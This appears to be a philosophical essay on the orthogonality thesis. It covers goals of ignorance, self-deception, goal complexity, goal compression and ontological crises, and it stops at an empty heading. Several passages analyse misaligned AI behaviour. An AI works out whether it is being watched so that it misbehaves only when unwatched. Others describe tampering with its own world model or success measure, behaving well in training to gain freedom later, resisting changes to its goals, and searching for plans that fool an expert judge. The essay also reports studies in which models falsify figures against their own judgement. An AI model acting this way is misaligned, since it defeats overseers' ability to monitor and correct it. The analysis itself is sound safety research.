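Staying ignorant of a fact tends to be harder for a more intelligent agent, and harder when there are more clues to avoid. If an agent wants not to know who sent an anonymous letter, it can safely examine the envelope if it is unintelligent, but a very intelligent agent might identify the sender from the handwriting and postmark, so it has to avoid the envelope too. It can probably manage this for one letter. If the fact affects almost everything, such as whether the people around it have minds, the agent would have to avoid so much that it could hardly act intelligently. Wanting not to know something is therefore usually an inefficient goal, and it is close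 to impossible only when the fact is connected to very many others.

### Knowing enough to stay ignorant

In *Information Avoidance*, a review of research on people, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count ignorance as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if it were free. Any agent that avoids information on purpose must likewise know that it is available. The agent must also know roughly what there is to find out and where it might come across it, or it will find out by accident.

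An agent that wants to avoid a question has little difficulty, since a goal such as "never learn who sent the letter" doesn't reveal the sender. It is harder to avoid only one of the possible answers, because an agent that reasons correctly learns something from not hearing the others. Suppose a woman asks a friend to tell her the result of a medical test only if it is good. If the friend is reliable, she can infer from silence that the result is bad. If good and bad results are equally likely and the friend forgets to pass on good news half the time, silence still lowers the chance of a good result from 1/2 to 1/3.

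The social theorist Jon Elster describes a more basic obstacle in *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983. He argues that some mental states, such as spontaneity, arise only as by-products of actions taken for other reasons, because trying to produce them prevents them. A person can choose not to open a letter, but may be unable to deliberately forget one they have read, since trying to forget something keeps it in mind. Elster considers the objection that indirect techniques could produce such states. A computer program may have a direct method, which is to delete the memory, but it would also have to delete everything the memory had affected, including the note explaining why it made the deletion.

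People sometimes give things up to remain ignorant. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that Golman and colleagues review, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for another type that most participants considered more serious. Everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had been tested, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of these, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they were afraid of it. The others may have had different reasons for not returning, such as being busy.

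Many more people say they would prefer ignorance when the question is hypothetical. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed more than 2,000 people in Germany and Spain. According to Scientific American, 90% would not want to know when or how their partner would die, 87% the date of their own death, and more than 86% whether and when they would divorce. Nobody can offer this knowledge, so the answers don't show how much people would pay to avoid it.

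Most avoidance of knowledge probably doesn't come from a final goal of ignorance. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain it by the bad feelings that foreknowledge of death or divorce may bring and the pleasure of surprise that foreknowledge of happy events would spoil, which makes ignorance a means to feeling better. Some people may also only want to put the knowledge off, and *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) counts delay as avoidance. Still, the research shows that agents of ordinary human intelligence can care about the contents of their own minds and act on that quite competently, partly because the facts they avoid affect only some of their decisions.

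### Wanting to go on believing something

An agent can stay ignorant of a fact by avoiding sources of information about it, but to keep a belief it may have to discount evidence it already has. People do this, and it affects their judgement. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, Babcock and others asked negotiators to predict how a judge would decide a lawsuit, and paid them for accuracy. Negotiators who knew which side they were on before they read the case materials made more biased predictions than those who found out afterwards, and they were more likely to fail to settle, which cost them money.

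Philosophers have long argued about whether people can deliberately deceive themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that arise if self-deception is like deceiving another person. In the static paradox, the deceiver must know the truth while the deceived person believes a falsehood, so a self-deceiver would have to believe both at once. In the dynamic paradox, a self-deceiver would know about the trick and so would not fall for it.

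One way around both paradoxes is to spread the deception over time. The encyclopedia's example is an official who breaks the law, destroys the records and forges a diary that shows her to be innocent, expecting to forget what she has done. A year later, when investigators ask, she consults her diary and sincerely believes she did nothing wrong. She never holds contradictory beliefs, and she has forgotten the deception by the time it works.

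This method works only if the official forgets using it. If she remembered arranging to believe in her own innocence whether or not she was innocent, her diary would be worthless to her as evidence, because it would read the same either way. The encyclopedia describes an atheist who sets out to acquire a belief in God and remembers doing so, but she can excuse her method by deciding that God's grace led her to the truth. An agent that is good at reasoning about itself would often lack such an excuse, and it might also work out what it had done from gaps in its records. Greater intelligence therefore makes this kind of belief harder to protect, unless the agent also gives up some of its ability to investigate itself.

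Other philosophers divide the mind into a part that deceives and a part that believes. An engineer could build a machine this way, but for the machine to remain capable, the part that knows the truth would have to guide most of its decisions. It would then be doubtful that the machine as a whole believes the falsehood. Bostrom argues that an agent has a motivation only if that motivation plays a role in its decisions, and the same seems to hold for beliefs.

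The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that self-deception, unlike deceiving another person, needs no intention to deceive. It needs only a false belief that comes from treating the evidence in a biased way, when the evidence as a whole supports the opposite. The encyclopedia's example is a mother who misreads the signs that her daughter has learning difficulties because she badly wants it not to be true. This account avoids the paradoxes, but a standing bias affects every conclusion that depends on the belief. The mother may reject good advice from teachers and then conclude that the teachers are incompetent.

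Protecting a belief from evidence can leave an agent worse off than ignorance would. An agent that knows nothing about a series of coins and guesses at random wins about half its bets. An agent that insists on heads when the evidence makes tails 90% likely wins about a tenth. The harm is small if the belief happens to be true, but an agent that refuses to check cannot rely on that.

An agent can also hold a false belief forever without wanting to, deceiving itself or forgetting anything. If its designer assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a false statement, no evidence can lower that probability under standard Bayesian updating. The agent would also accept a bet on the statement at any odds, so anyone who noticed could take everything it owned. Its belief is stable, but it keeps its resources only if nobody exploits it.

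### How far self-reference spreads

*Self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis* argues that goals about one's own mind are everywhere, because the exception to the thesis covers any goal that refers to even a component of the agent's intelligence. The post accepts that the thesis holds in full for an AI that plays chess, because the board doesn't contain the AI.

The post's argument that an AI acting on the physical world must value an accurate picture of it rests on a particular design. The design has a world model that predicts events, a value function that ranks states of the universe, and a search function that uses both to choose actions. Something has to keep the world model accurate, so two processes of optimisation run at once. The search function tries to make the world match the values. The process that updates the world model tries to make predictions match the world, and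 it could also do this by getting the world to match its predictions. The post gives two ways this could go wrong:

- If the world model is much smarter, it might give the search function a false picture, so that the search function acts in a way that makes the model's predictions come true.
- If the search function is much smarter, it might tamper with the world model until the model reports that everything is as the values demand. This is an example of wireheading, which means getting a high score by interfering with whatever measures it.

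The proposed solution is to add "don't break the world model" to the agent's values. One commenter objected to treating the model and the values as separate agents in conflict. Another pointed out that a world model that deceives the search function would need an accurate picture of the world, a false one to present, and a way to work out which falsehood would have the desired effect. That would make it a second complete agent inside the first, and the design would also waste computation on inventing falsehoods.

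Whether an agent would tamper with its own measure of success depends on how it evaluates its plans. Suppose an agent can either make 1,000 paperclips or alter its paperclip counter to show a billion. If it uses its present world model to predict how many paperclips each plan would produce, it gets 1,000 and 0, so it makes paperclips. If its goal is a high reading on the counter, it alters the counter. One commenter argued that the second agent has achieved a different goal, which doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis. This agent may also stay intelligent, because it still has to protect the counter from anyone who might reset it. It harms its own mind only if the easiest way to get a high reading is to damage the machinery it thinks with.

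The commenter who raised the possibility of an outside optimiser suggested that an agent restricted by its own self-reference could build a separate, unrestricted one to pursue its goals. The post's author replied that the two would still refer to each other, so the circle would only be larger. This is true, but a circle of references doesn't limit anything by itself. A person who wants to visit Paris has a goal that refers to herself, and achieving it leaves her as intelligent as before. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. That goal is entirely about the agent's own mind, and achieving it might replace the goal without reducing the agent's intelligence.

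The post therefore extends the exception much too far. Almost every goal about the physical world involves the agent somehow, but an agent can achieve most such goals without damaging its ability to predict or plan.

### Ignorance as a safety measure

People who build AI systems often want them not to know certain things. Developers may remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from a model's training data. Testers may hide from a model that it is being tested, and operators may keep it off the internet. These measures impose ignorance from outside and don't require the system to want it, so they don't depend on any goal that the orthogonality thesis excludes.

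Good's theorem implies that a system can have a reason to get around these measures. Suppose a system could gain 10 by misbehaving when nobody is watching and would lose 30 if someone were. If it thinks there is an even chance that someone is watching, misbehaving has an expected value of −10, so it behaves well. If it could find out, it would misbehave only when unwatched and would expect to gain 5, so it has a reason to find out. Even an uncertain clue makes misbehaviour worthwhile if it lowers the system's estimate of the chance of being watched below one in four. Imposed ignorance works as long as the system cannot infer what people have hidden, and inference is a large part of intelligence.

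Other proposals require the system itself to avoid knowledge or ability. Yudkowsky has proposed an AI that is averse to modelling human minds in detail, partly so that it cannot manipulate people well. A designer might also want an AI that prefers not to become more intelligent. Armstrong's wording excludes that preference because it refers directly to the agent's intelligence. But the preference does not undermine itself, since an agent could satisfy it indefinitely by staying at its present level. The main threat would come from rivals that kept improving.

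An aversion to modelling minds would handicap the agent far more, because nearly everything people do is evidence about how they think. The agent would have to value its ignorance more than all the better decisions this knowledge would allow, and its designers would have to strengthen that preference as its opportunities grew. It could also technically satisfy either goal by building or hiring another system that modelled people or became more intelligent on its behalf. The goals would therefore have to cover whatever the agent creates and consults, which makes them harder to specify.

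An agent designed to act as though nobody will press its shutdown button can still know the true probability that someone will, because it can leave that probability out of its decisions.

An agent with a strong final desire not to know something can be dangerous, because it has a reason to stop an operator from telling it, just as a paperclip maximiser has a reason to stop someone from closing its factory. If the unwanted knowledge is that its instructions were mistaken, telling it may be the operator's only way to correct it.

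## Goals too complex for the agent that holds them

A goal can conflict with intelligence because of its content, as a wish for ignorance can. It can also burden an agent just by being long, because the agent has to store and consult it. Bostrom and Armstrong both make an exception for complex goals, but only Armstrong's restricts what a highly intelligent agent can want. A bigger mind escapes the memory limit that Bostrom describes, whereas Armstrong's example, a goal that takes five planets to store, would cripple any agent.

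Armstrong also excludes goals that take years to check, which is a different problem from length. "Build a white statue if White can force a win at chess, and a black one if not" fits on one line, but no existing computer can work out which statue to build. A table that marks a billion situations as good or bad is long but quick to use, since the agent looks up a single entry. Slow goals mostly fail Arbital's test of tractability, because someone paid to build the right statue couldn't work out which one it was either, but long goals need a separate argument.

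### How many goals are too long

One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20 outcomes from best to worst, so an agent needs up to 62 bits to record which ranking it has. Recording a ranking of 1,000 outcomes takes about 8,530 bits, roughly a kilobyte.

However, the number of possible outcomes grows much faster than the number of facts that describe them. A world fully described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states. If a goal sorts these states into good and bad with no pattern, the agent needs one bit per state to represent the goal.

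| Yes-or-no facts | Possible states | Space that a patternless goal takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 134 megabytes |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 141 terabytes |
| 169 | about 7 × 10⁵⁰ | five or six planets like the Earth, at one bit per atom |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 20 billion bits for every atom in the observable universe |

No code can shorten most of these goals by much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than goals. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. By this count, almost no goal about 300 facts could fit into any machine.

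The goals that people state have patterns, so they take far less space to write down than patternless goals. "Make as many of the 300 facts true as possible" is one sentence. An agent could instead give each fact its own 32-bit weight, which takes 1.2 kilobytes. If it also weighted every pair and triple of facts, so that it could care about how they combine, its goal would take about 18 megabytes. Somebody who dictated a million words a year for 80 years would produce about half a gigabyte of text, enough to describe a very intricate goal. A patternless goal about only 32 facts would take up the same space.

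Lincoln Cannon uses the first way of counting, which gives every conceivable goal the same weight, when he objects in both *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012) and *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* that innumerable purposes are beyond any agent's capacity. The objection is correct, even for a superintelligence, but it is little help in predicting which agents anyone will meet. Nobody could write down one of the excluded goals, so nobody could build it into a machine. Training might produce a messy goal by accident, but any goal that ends up in a machine's memory is short enough to fit there. Nearly all the weight in Cannon's count therefore falls on goals that nobody could choose and no process could produce.

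A commenter on a draft of Armstrong's paper noticed the same thing and proposed a different thesis. If a goal is any ranking of states of the world, the commenter wrote, then any language can express only a vanishingly small minority of goals. The commenter suggested that defenders of orthogonality really mean that if an agent with goal G is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G is possible too. This version handles complexity well because it excludes goals too long for any agent to hold, and more intelligent agents usually have more memory. It handles the wish to be stupid less well, since an unintelligent agent can have that wish for life, while a highly intelligent one might lose its intelligence by acting on it. It also does not address goals that only very large agents can hold.

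### Pointing to a goal instead of storing it

An agent with little memory can still have a complex goal if the goal is indirect, as in Christiano's example of wanting whatever is written in an envelope. The instruction to follow the envelope is equally short whether the letter inside has one page or a million. A machine with one gigabyte of memory could pursue a goal that fills ten gigabytes on another computer by looking up the passages relevant to each decision. Bostrom's limit is therefore weaker than it appears, at least for agents that can read a goal stored outside their own memory.

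An agent cannot hold one of the table's patternless goals by pointing to a letter that specifies it, because no letter could contain 2³⁰⁰ bits. If a short procedure could generate the letter, the goal would have a short description and so would not be patternless.

Indirect goals also have drawbacks. An agent that loses access to the letter no longer knows what to do, and the parts of it that work without consulting the letter have less to guide them, which is one source of the efficiency penalty that Christiano suspects. An agent that wants to do whatever the letter says at the time can succeed most easily by rewriting it to contain a trivial request. Tying the goal to what the letter said on 1 January removes this incentive, but then the agent depends on records that someone may have forged.

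Many proposals for safe AI define the AI's goal by a person's judgement rather than by a written text. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, an essay on how training shapes an AI's goals, gives the example of an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person expects a plan to produce. This agent cares about high estimates rather than diamonds, so it has a reason to search for plans that the person overrates.

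More intelligence makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 100,000 produces no diamonds but contains an argument that persuades the expert to expect a million. Suppose also that the expert estimates every other plan correctly, at 1,000 diamonds or fewer. An agent that considers 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding a deceptive one, while an agent that considers a million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

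*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* looks for ways of training an AI that do not need a judge nobody can fool. A goal can also refer to the thing being judged instead of the judge's verdict, such as whatever would in fact make certain people's lives go well. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an indirect goal of this sort. It takes one sentence to state but an enormous amount of work to evaluate.

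### When an agent deletes part of its goal

An agent that can store its whole goal may still decide that part of it is not worth the space. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, but he also discusses exceptional systems that will want to modify them. Bostrom writes that an agent "may trash that part" of its goal if storing it uses resources likely to be worth more than the part itself.

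Suppose a paperclip maximiser's goal includes a clause about paperclips on the ocean floor. The agent loses 1 unit of value by keeping the clause. The clause has a 0.1% chance of ever affecting a decision, and if it did, deciding without it would lose 100 units. Deleting the clause has an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units but avoids the loss of 1 unit, for an average gain of 0.9. The agent would keep the clause if the chance were above 1%, or if the possible loss were above 1,000 units.

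The agent makes this comparison using its present goal, including the clause it is about to delete. Gandhi refuses the pill by the same reasoning, but here the reasoning favours a change. The changes can still add up. Deleting 1,000 independent clauses of this kind saves 1,000 and has an expected loss of 100, so the agent gains on average. However, there is a 63% chance that at least one deleted clause would have mattered.

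Deletion is seldom the best option, though, because an agent can use an indirect goal instead, moving the clause to an archive and keeping a short note of where it is. This might lose 0.02. Even a one-in-ten chance that the archive will be unreadable when needed adds an expected loss of only 0.01, for a total of 0.03, compared with 0.1 for deletion.

Storing a clause also takes fewer resources as technology improves, and a very capable agent usually has more at stake in each decision. Both make an agent more likely to keep its clauses, so this exception applies mostly to agents with few resources. The greater danger is a wrong estimate. If the real chance that the clause will matter is 2% instead of 0.1%, deleting it loses 2 units to save 1, and the agent's remaining goal gives it no reason to count the deletion as a mistake.

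### Whether smarter agents drift towards simpler goals

Some writers suspect that intelligence itself simplifies goals, even when an agent has plenty of room to store complex ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a three-step version of this argument in *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* (2024). He was reconstructing Yudkowsky's ideas and did not necessarily endorse the argument.

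1. Intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns, and a pattern lets an agent replace many separate facts with one short description. More intelligent agents will therefore have more compressed concepts.
2. The simplest goals can be scored separately in each small region of space and then added up, and they apply everywhere. "As many squiggles as possible", where a squiggle is some tiny molecular shape, is simpler than "more squiggles in this room", because "room" is a human notion with many borderline cases.
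3. If compression affects goals as well as beliefs, the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will drift towards filling the universe with something like squiggles.

Training by reward may not prevent this drift, even though it would penalise an AI that made squiggles. An AI that understands its situation could behave well during training because it expects to gain more freedom later. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on its final goal, so a general pressure towards simplicity in training could simplify the goal without changing anything the trainers see. Ngo compares this process to the way some philosophers reduce all of morality to maximising pleasure, and in extreme cases would like to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

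Commenters raised several objections to the first step. One pointed out that smarter animals represent more things as well as representing them better. A mouse has no concept of calculus to compress, and goals seem to become more complex from single-celled organisms to dogs to people. Ngo conceded that relying on compressed knowledge takes time. All of chemistry follows in principle from basic physics, but deriving it afresh each time would be very slow, so even a superintelligence would store a great many particular facts. He then defended a weaker claim, that intelligent agents organise their knowledge under a few general principles. A park ranger who learns about evolution, for example, keeps every fact about the animals but now sees how the facts fit together.

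Another objection is that an agent can shorten the description of its goal without changing the goal. One commenter imagined a simple AI that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers up to 10. When it becomes more intelligent, it realises that it has to pick an even number, which takes fewer bits to store and allows the same five choices. Ngo replied with the example of a person who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round. Keeping exactly that goal would now require an elaborate description of an imaginary flat world, so the person is more likely to adopt a simple substitute, such as going into space. His reply works for goals whose terms no longer fit what the agent knows about the world, which is a separate problem from the length of the description.

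The disagreement depends on whether the compression loses anything. An agent has every reason to replace the list with "even numbers", since nothing is lost. But replacing "people should flourish" with "there should be as much pleasure as possible" loses a great deal, and an agent that wanted people to flourish would allow it only if the saving was worth the loss, as in Bostrom's calculation. Ngo's own strongest objection is similar. He argues that AIs will not want their goals to change and will give up some intelligence if necessary to preserve them. Unlike safeguards that people impose, this resistance does not weaken as AIs become more capable.

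An AI does not control its own training, so a pressure towards simplicity can shorten its goal whether or not it would approve, especially if its behaviour gives the trainers no reason to intervene. This makes the compression argument more plausible for systems still in training than for mature agents that control their own design. Ngo grants that the argument is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns which goals are likely, not which are possible. Even a commenter who defended the general worry guessed that only about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and thought that others might have goals far more complicated than human ones.

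### Whether human values are too complex

Human values are more complex than a wish for paperclips. They involve friendship, fairness, privacy, grief, humour and much else, with exceptions that people often recognise only when a case comes up. But each person's values fit in a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and also does everything else that person does, so a machine with more memory should be able to store them. The values of everyone alive conflict and would take far more space, but a gigabyte for each of eight billion people would total eight billion gigabytes, a small fraction of the world's data storage.

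People have also failed to specify much simpler goals, which suggests that complexity is not the main difficulty. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* reports that people have failed to find a way to grade plans that an AI could not exploit, whether the goal was to protect humans, produce diamonds or move strawberries onto plates. If the simple goals are about as hard to specify as the complex one, most of the difficulty must come from something they share. This evidence is limited, though, because people might one day solve the strawberry problem and still find human values much harder to specify.

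Language models now give more direct evidence about how much space human values need. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour were in 15 situations, for example laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately than any participant's own ratings did. In a repeat with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

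The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they had to predict the average while each participant gave only a personal rating. The models also made some strange mistakes, often the same ones. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3 out of 9, while people gave it nearly 8.

Moral reasoning is a harder test than etiquette. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested three leading models on dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the considerations a good answer should cover. When the models answered freely, they earned only 68–72% of the available marks. When asked to write such lists themselves, they captured 84–89% of what was in the philosophers' lists.

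Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, captured 86%. Its eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 16 gigabytes. A file that fits on a laptop therefore holds most of the considerations that professional philosophers think relevant. However, Zhu and Lazar used another language model to judge the matches, and listing a consideration is easier than giving it the right weight.

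Models' picture of human values is less accurate about how much weight people give them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes work in which larger models matched the average human preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but applied them almost without exception, whereas people's preferences were more graded. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models to assess a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. Like the human participants, the models judged the doctor who reported it more favorably. But people rated the whistleblower as no more eager to help others than the silent doctor and slightly more hostile, while every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help. An AI that acted on this picture would agree with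 people in ordinary cases but might trust the wrong person in an unusual one.

### Representing values and acting on them

A model can represent human values accurately without having them as its goals, just as a con artist can understand other people's values without sharing them. Even an excellent description of human values may have no effect on an agent's choices.

Recent experiments have found this gap in working systems. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for a user. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a woman. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models such as Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs on tasks of this kind. When the user's instruction included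 one sentence stating the danger, the rate fell to 1.1–22.0%.

The agents had nearly always opened the relevant page, and they recognised the harm when Zhou and colleagues asked them about the same pages. Models that reasoned before acting often wrote down the conflict and made the booking anyway. Indifference to Mei is not the only possible explanation, because the agents also ignored facts on the screen, and somewhat more often, in a control experiment that replaced the safety limits with budget limits. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but in three of the five set-ups with these models, this was partly because they left many harmless tasks unfinished.

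*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in tasks that don't involve morality. In simple grid worlds described in text, agents often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than their behaviour suggested. Some of the gap therefore seems to be general to these systems rather than specific to how they handle human values.

How developers train a model after it has learned from text can make a large difference to the gap between what it judges right and what it does. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models dilemmas in two forms, one asking what a character ought to do and the other putting the model in the character's place. In one dilemma, a hospital administrator can earn a bonus that covers three jobs by reporting an average emergency-room wait of 29 minutes instead of the true 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct,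 a small open model, judged that the administrator should report 38 minutes, but when it played the administrator, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the dilemmas that passed the study's screening, and did so more often under pressure to misbehave than without it.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same kind of gap. The test detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same underlying Llama 3.1 model. Both started with the same knowledge of right and wrong, so a lack of capacity to represent human values cannot explain the difference.

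Asking the two models whose choices differed from their judgements to reason about the stakes before acting reduced the difference. But the reasoning followed written rules more than the purposes behind them. In a separate set of dilemmas where obeying a rule about getting approval would harm someone absent, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards obeying it.

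## Goals stated in terms that better knowledge discards

An agent with ample room to store its goal can still not know what would satisfy it, if the goal refers to something that is no longer in the agent's improved picture of the world. Armstrong's exclusions do not cover this difficulty. He assumes that the goal can be measured, and remarks in a footnote that measurement raises the symbol grounding problem (how a symbol comes to stand for a thing in the world), which he leaves aside.

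Better knowledge may *refine* a term, as when people learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and everything they used to call hot is still hot. It may *split* a term into several candidates that used to coincide, as "my future self" would split if people could make exact copies of themselves. Or it may *empty* a term by showing that it refers to nothing. Ngo (2022) points out in *Science-informed normativity* that scientists dropped phlogiston entirely but still use absolute space and time as approximations. Better knowledge therefore undermines a goal about phlogiston much more than a goal about distance.

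### De Blanc's method of translation

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposes a procedure for carrying a goal from an old ontology to a new one. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, it cannot apply its utility function until something translates the function into the new theory's terms.

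An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two models that preserves everything about how their states behave. De Blanc looks for a translation as close to an isomorphism as possible.

1. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and produces a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models.
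2. A map φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. A second map, written φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse.
3. Each model should be able to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, one can translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction.
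4. The sensor readings should also match. If A₀ and A₁ are tables of how likely each reading is in each state of the old and new models, then A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.
5. A program adds up all the mismatches and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total. It measures mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the approximation gives less probability to what really happens.
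6. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best map was this:

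| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle place has no counterpart, so the map sends it to a roughly equal mixture of old places 2 and 3. The old utility function is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Composing this function with the map gives 1 for new place 5 and 0 for the other four, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

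The translation is less exact than this result suggests. When the agent steps right from the middle, the old model's mixture of places 2 and 3 becomes a mixture of places 3 and 4. The reverse map sends old place 4 to new place 5, and old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715 and to new place 3 with probability 0.283. The round trip therefore predicts new place 4 with a probability of only about 0.36, although the agent always arrives there. The mismatch is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, where a perfect prediction would score 0. The sensor readings match almost perfectly, since in both models the agent sees neither end from the middle.

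The translated goal depends heavily on the map. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in old place 3, which is both third from the left and next to the right end. The translated values of the five new places are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent now heads for place 4, which is next to the right end. Place 3, which is third from the left, has only about half the value. The programmer might have meant either position.

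De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It doesn't handle continuous models, replaced sensors, or models whose time steps differ in length. It also uses only how states behave, not their labels. If a person in pain and an actor imitating pain moved and looked alike in both models, the method could not distinguish them.

Another limit is that the method must map every new state to some mixture of old states, so it cannot show that an old term refers to nothing. Applied to a phlogiston maximiser, it would probably produce an agent that values charcoal, because charcoal behaves in modern chemistry much as a substance rich in phlogiston was supposed to.

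### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that when an agent discovers what something consists of, it should by default value that thing as much as before. He imagines people who value a warm world for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered motion. They could despair, concluding that warmth was an illusion, or they could conclude that their bathwater is as warm as ever and that its warmth consists of the motion of particles.

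Yudkowsky thinks the despairing people have added to the physics a value judgement that warmth is worth wanting only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. He suggests asking what they would value if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it; they would probably just like warm water.

Yudkowsky doesn't think logic requires an agent that valued warmth to value the motion of particles once it learns that heat is that motion. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. Neither wants to become the other. Only a confused agent that hasn't yet decided between them has a choice to make, and he is appealing to its intuitions. His argument therefore supports the claim that a highly intelligent agent *can* keep a goal whose terms it has learned to analyse, but doesn't show that it will.

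Heat is an easy case because the old term and the new one match closely. Yudkowsky notes that translating the goal into the new terms would be harder if people had valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing. Even in physics the match involves choices, since a statistical account of heat depends on which microscopic arrangements one groups together.

### Taylor's argument from ontological change

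Taylor thinks such rescues usually distort the goal. She argues that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and that utility functions are most naturally expressed in some ontology, so an agent's goal tends to change with its intelligence. This would contradict the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and might contradict even the weak form if some values do not fit any realistic ontology.

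Taylor grants that translation would be harmless if the new theory only added detail to the old one. But when theories really change, the new one contradicts the old one in places. Relativity, for example, disagrees with Newton's mechanics about matters as basic as whether two distant events happen at the same time, so a translation between them has to distort something. One could measure the distortion and choose the translation with the least, as de Blanc does, but Taylor sees no reason to think any particular measure is correct. She thinks choosing a measure is closer to having a preference than to following a rule of rationality.

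The corridor illustrates her point, because no exact translation exists even there. An exact translation would give the same result whether the agent moved and then translated or translated and then moved. The left end must translate to the left end, because the agent can see when it is there. The place one step to the right must then translate to old place 2, the next to old place 3, and the next to old place 4, which is the right end. But that last place is the fourth of five in the new corridor, and the agent can see that it is not the end.

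Some distortion is unavoidable, and its form depends on how distortion is measured. A measure based only on the number of steps from the left would map the new middle place to old place 3. An agent that wants old place 3 would then value standing in the new middle place at 1 instead of 0.496.

In *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading*, Armstrong (2023) considers an agent that values carbon-12 and must decide whether carbon-13 counts too. The agent may value carbon-13 just as much if it also likes beauty, or exclude it if it is obsessed with purity. Armstrong concludes that no formula settles such cases, and that designers must work out how they want the agent to extend its goals and build that in.

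This also suggests a reply to Taylor. If choosing a translation requires a preference, a designer can include that preference in the goal, and the agent can then translate using only its own values. The goal becomes somewhat longer, but the agent need not become less capable. The reply only helps if the designer anticipated the kind of change that occurs, and a designer who could anticipate every change would already have the better ontology.

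Taylor's argument also affects some goals much more than others. Under every sensible measure, the right end of the corridor translates to the right end, so the original goal survives despite the distortion elsewhere. The goal of standing in old place 3 does change. Whether new knowledge alters a goal therefore depends on whether the old theory is wrong about the things the goal mentions, which is a reason to examine goals one at a time.

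### Ontological crises in people

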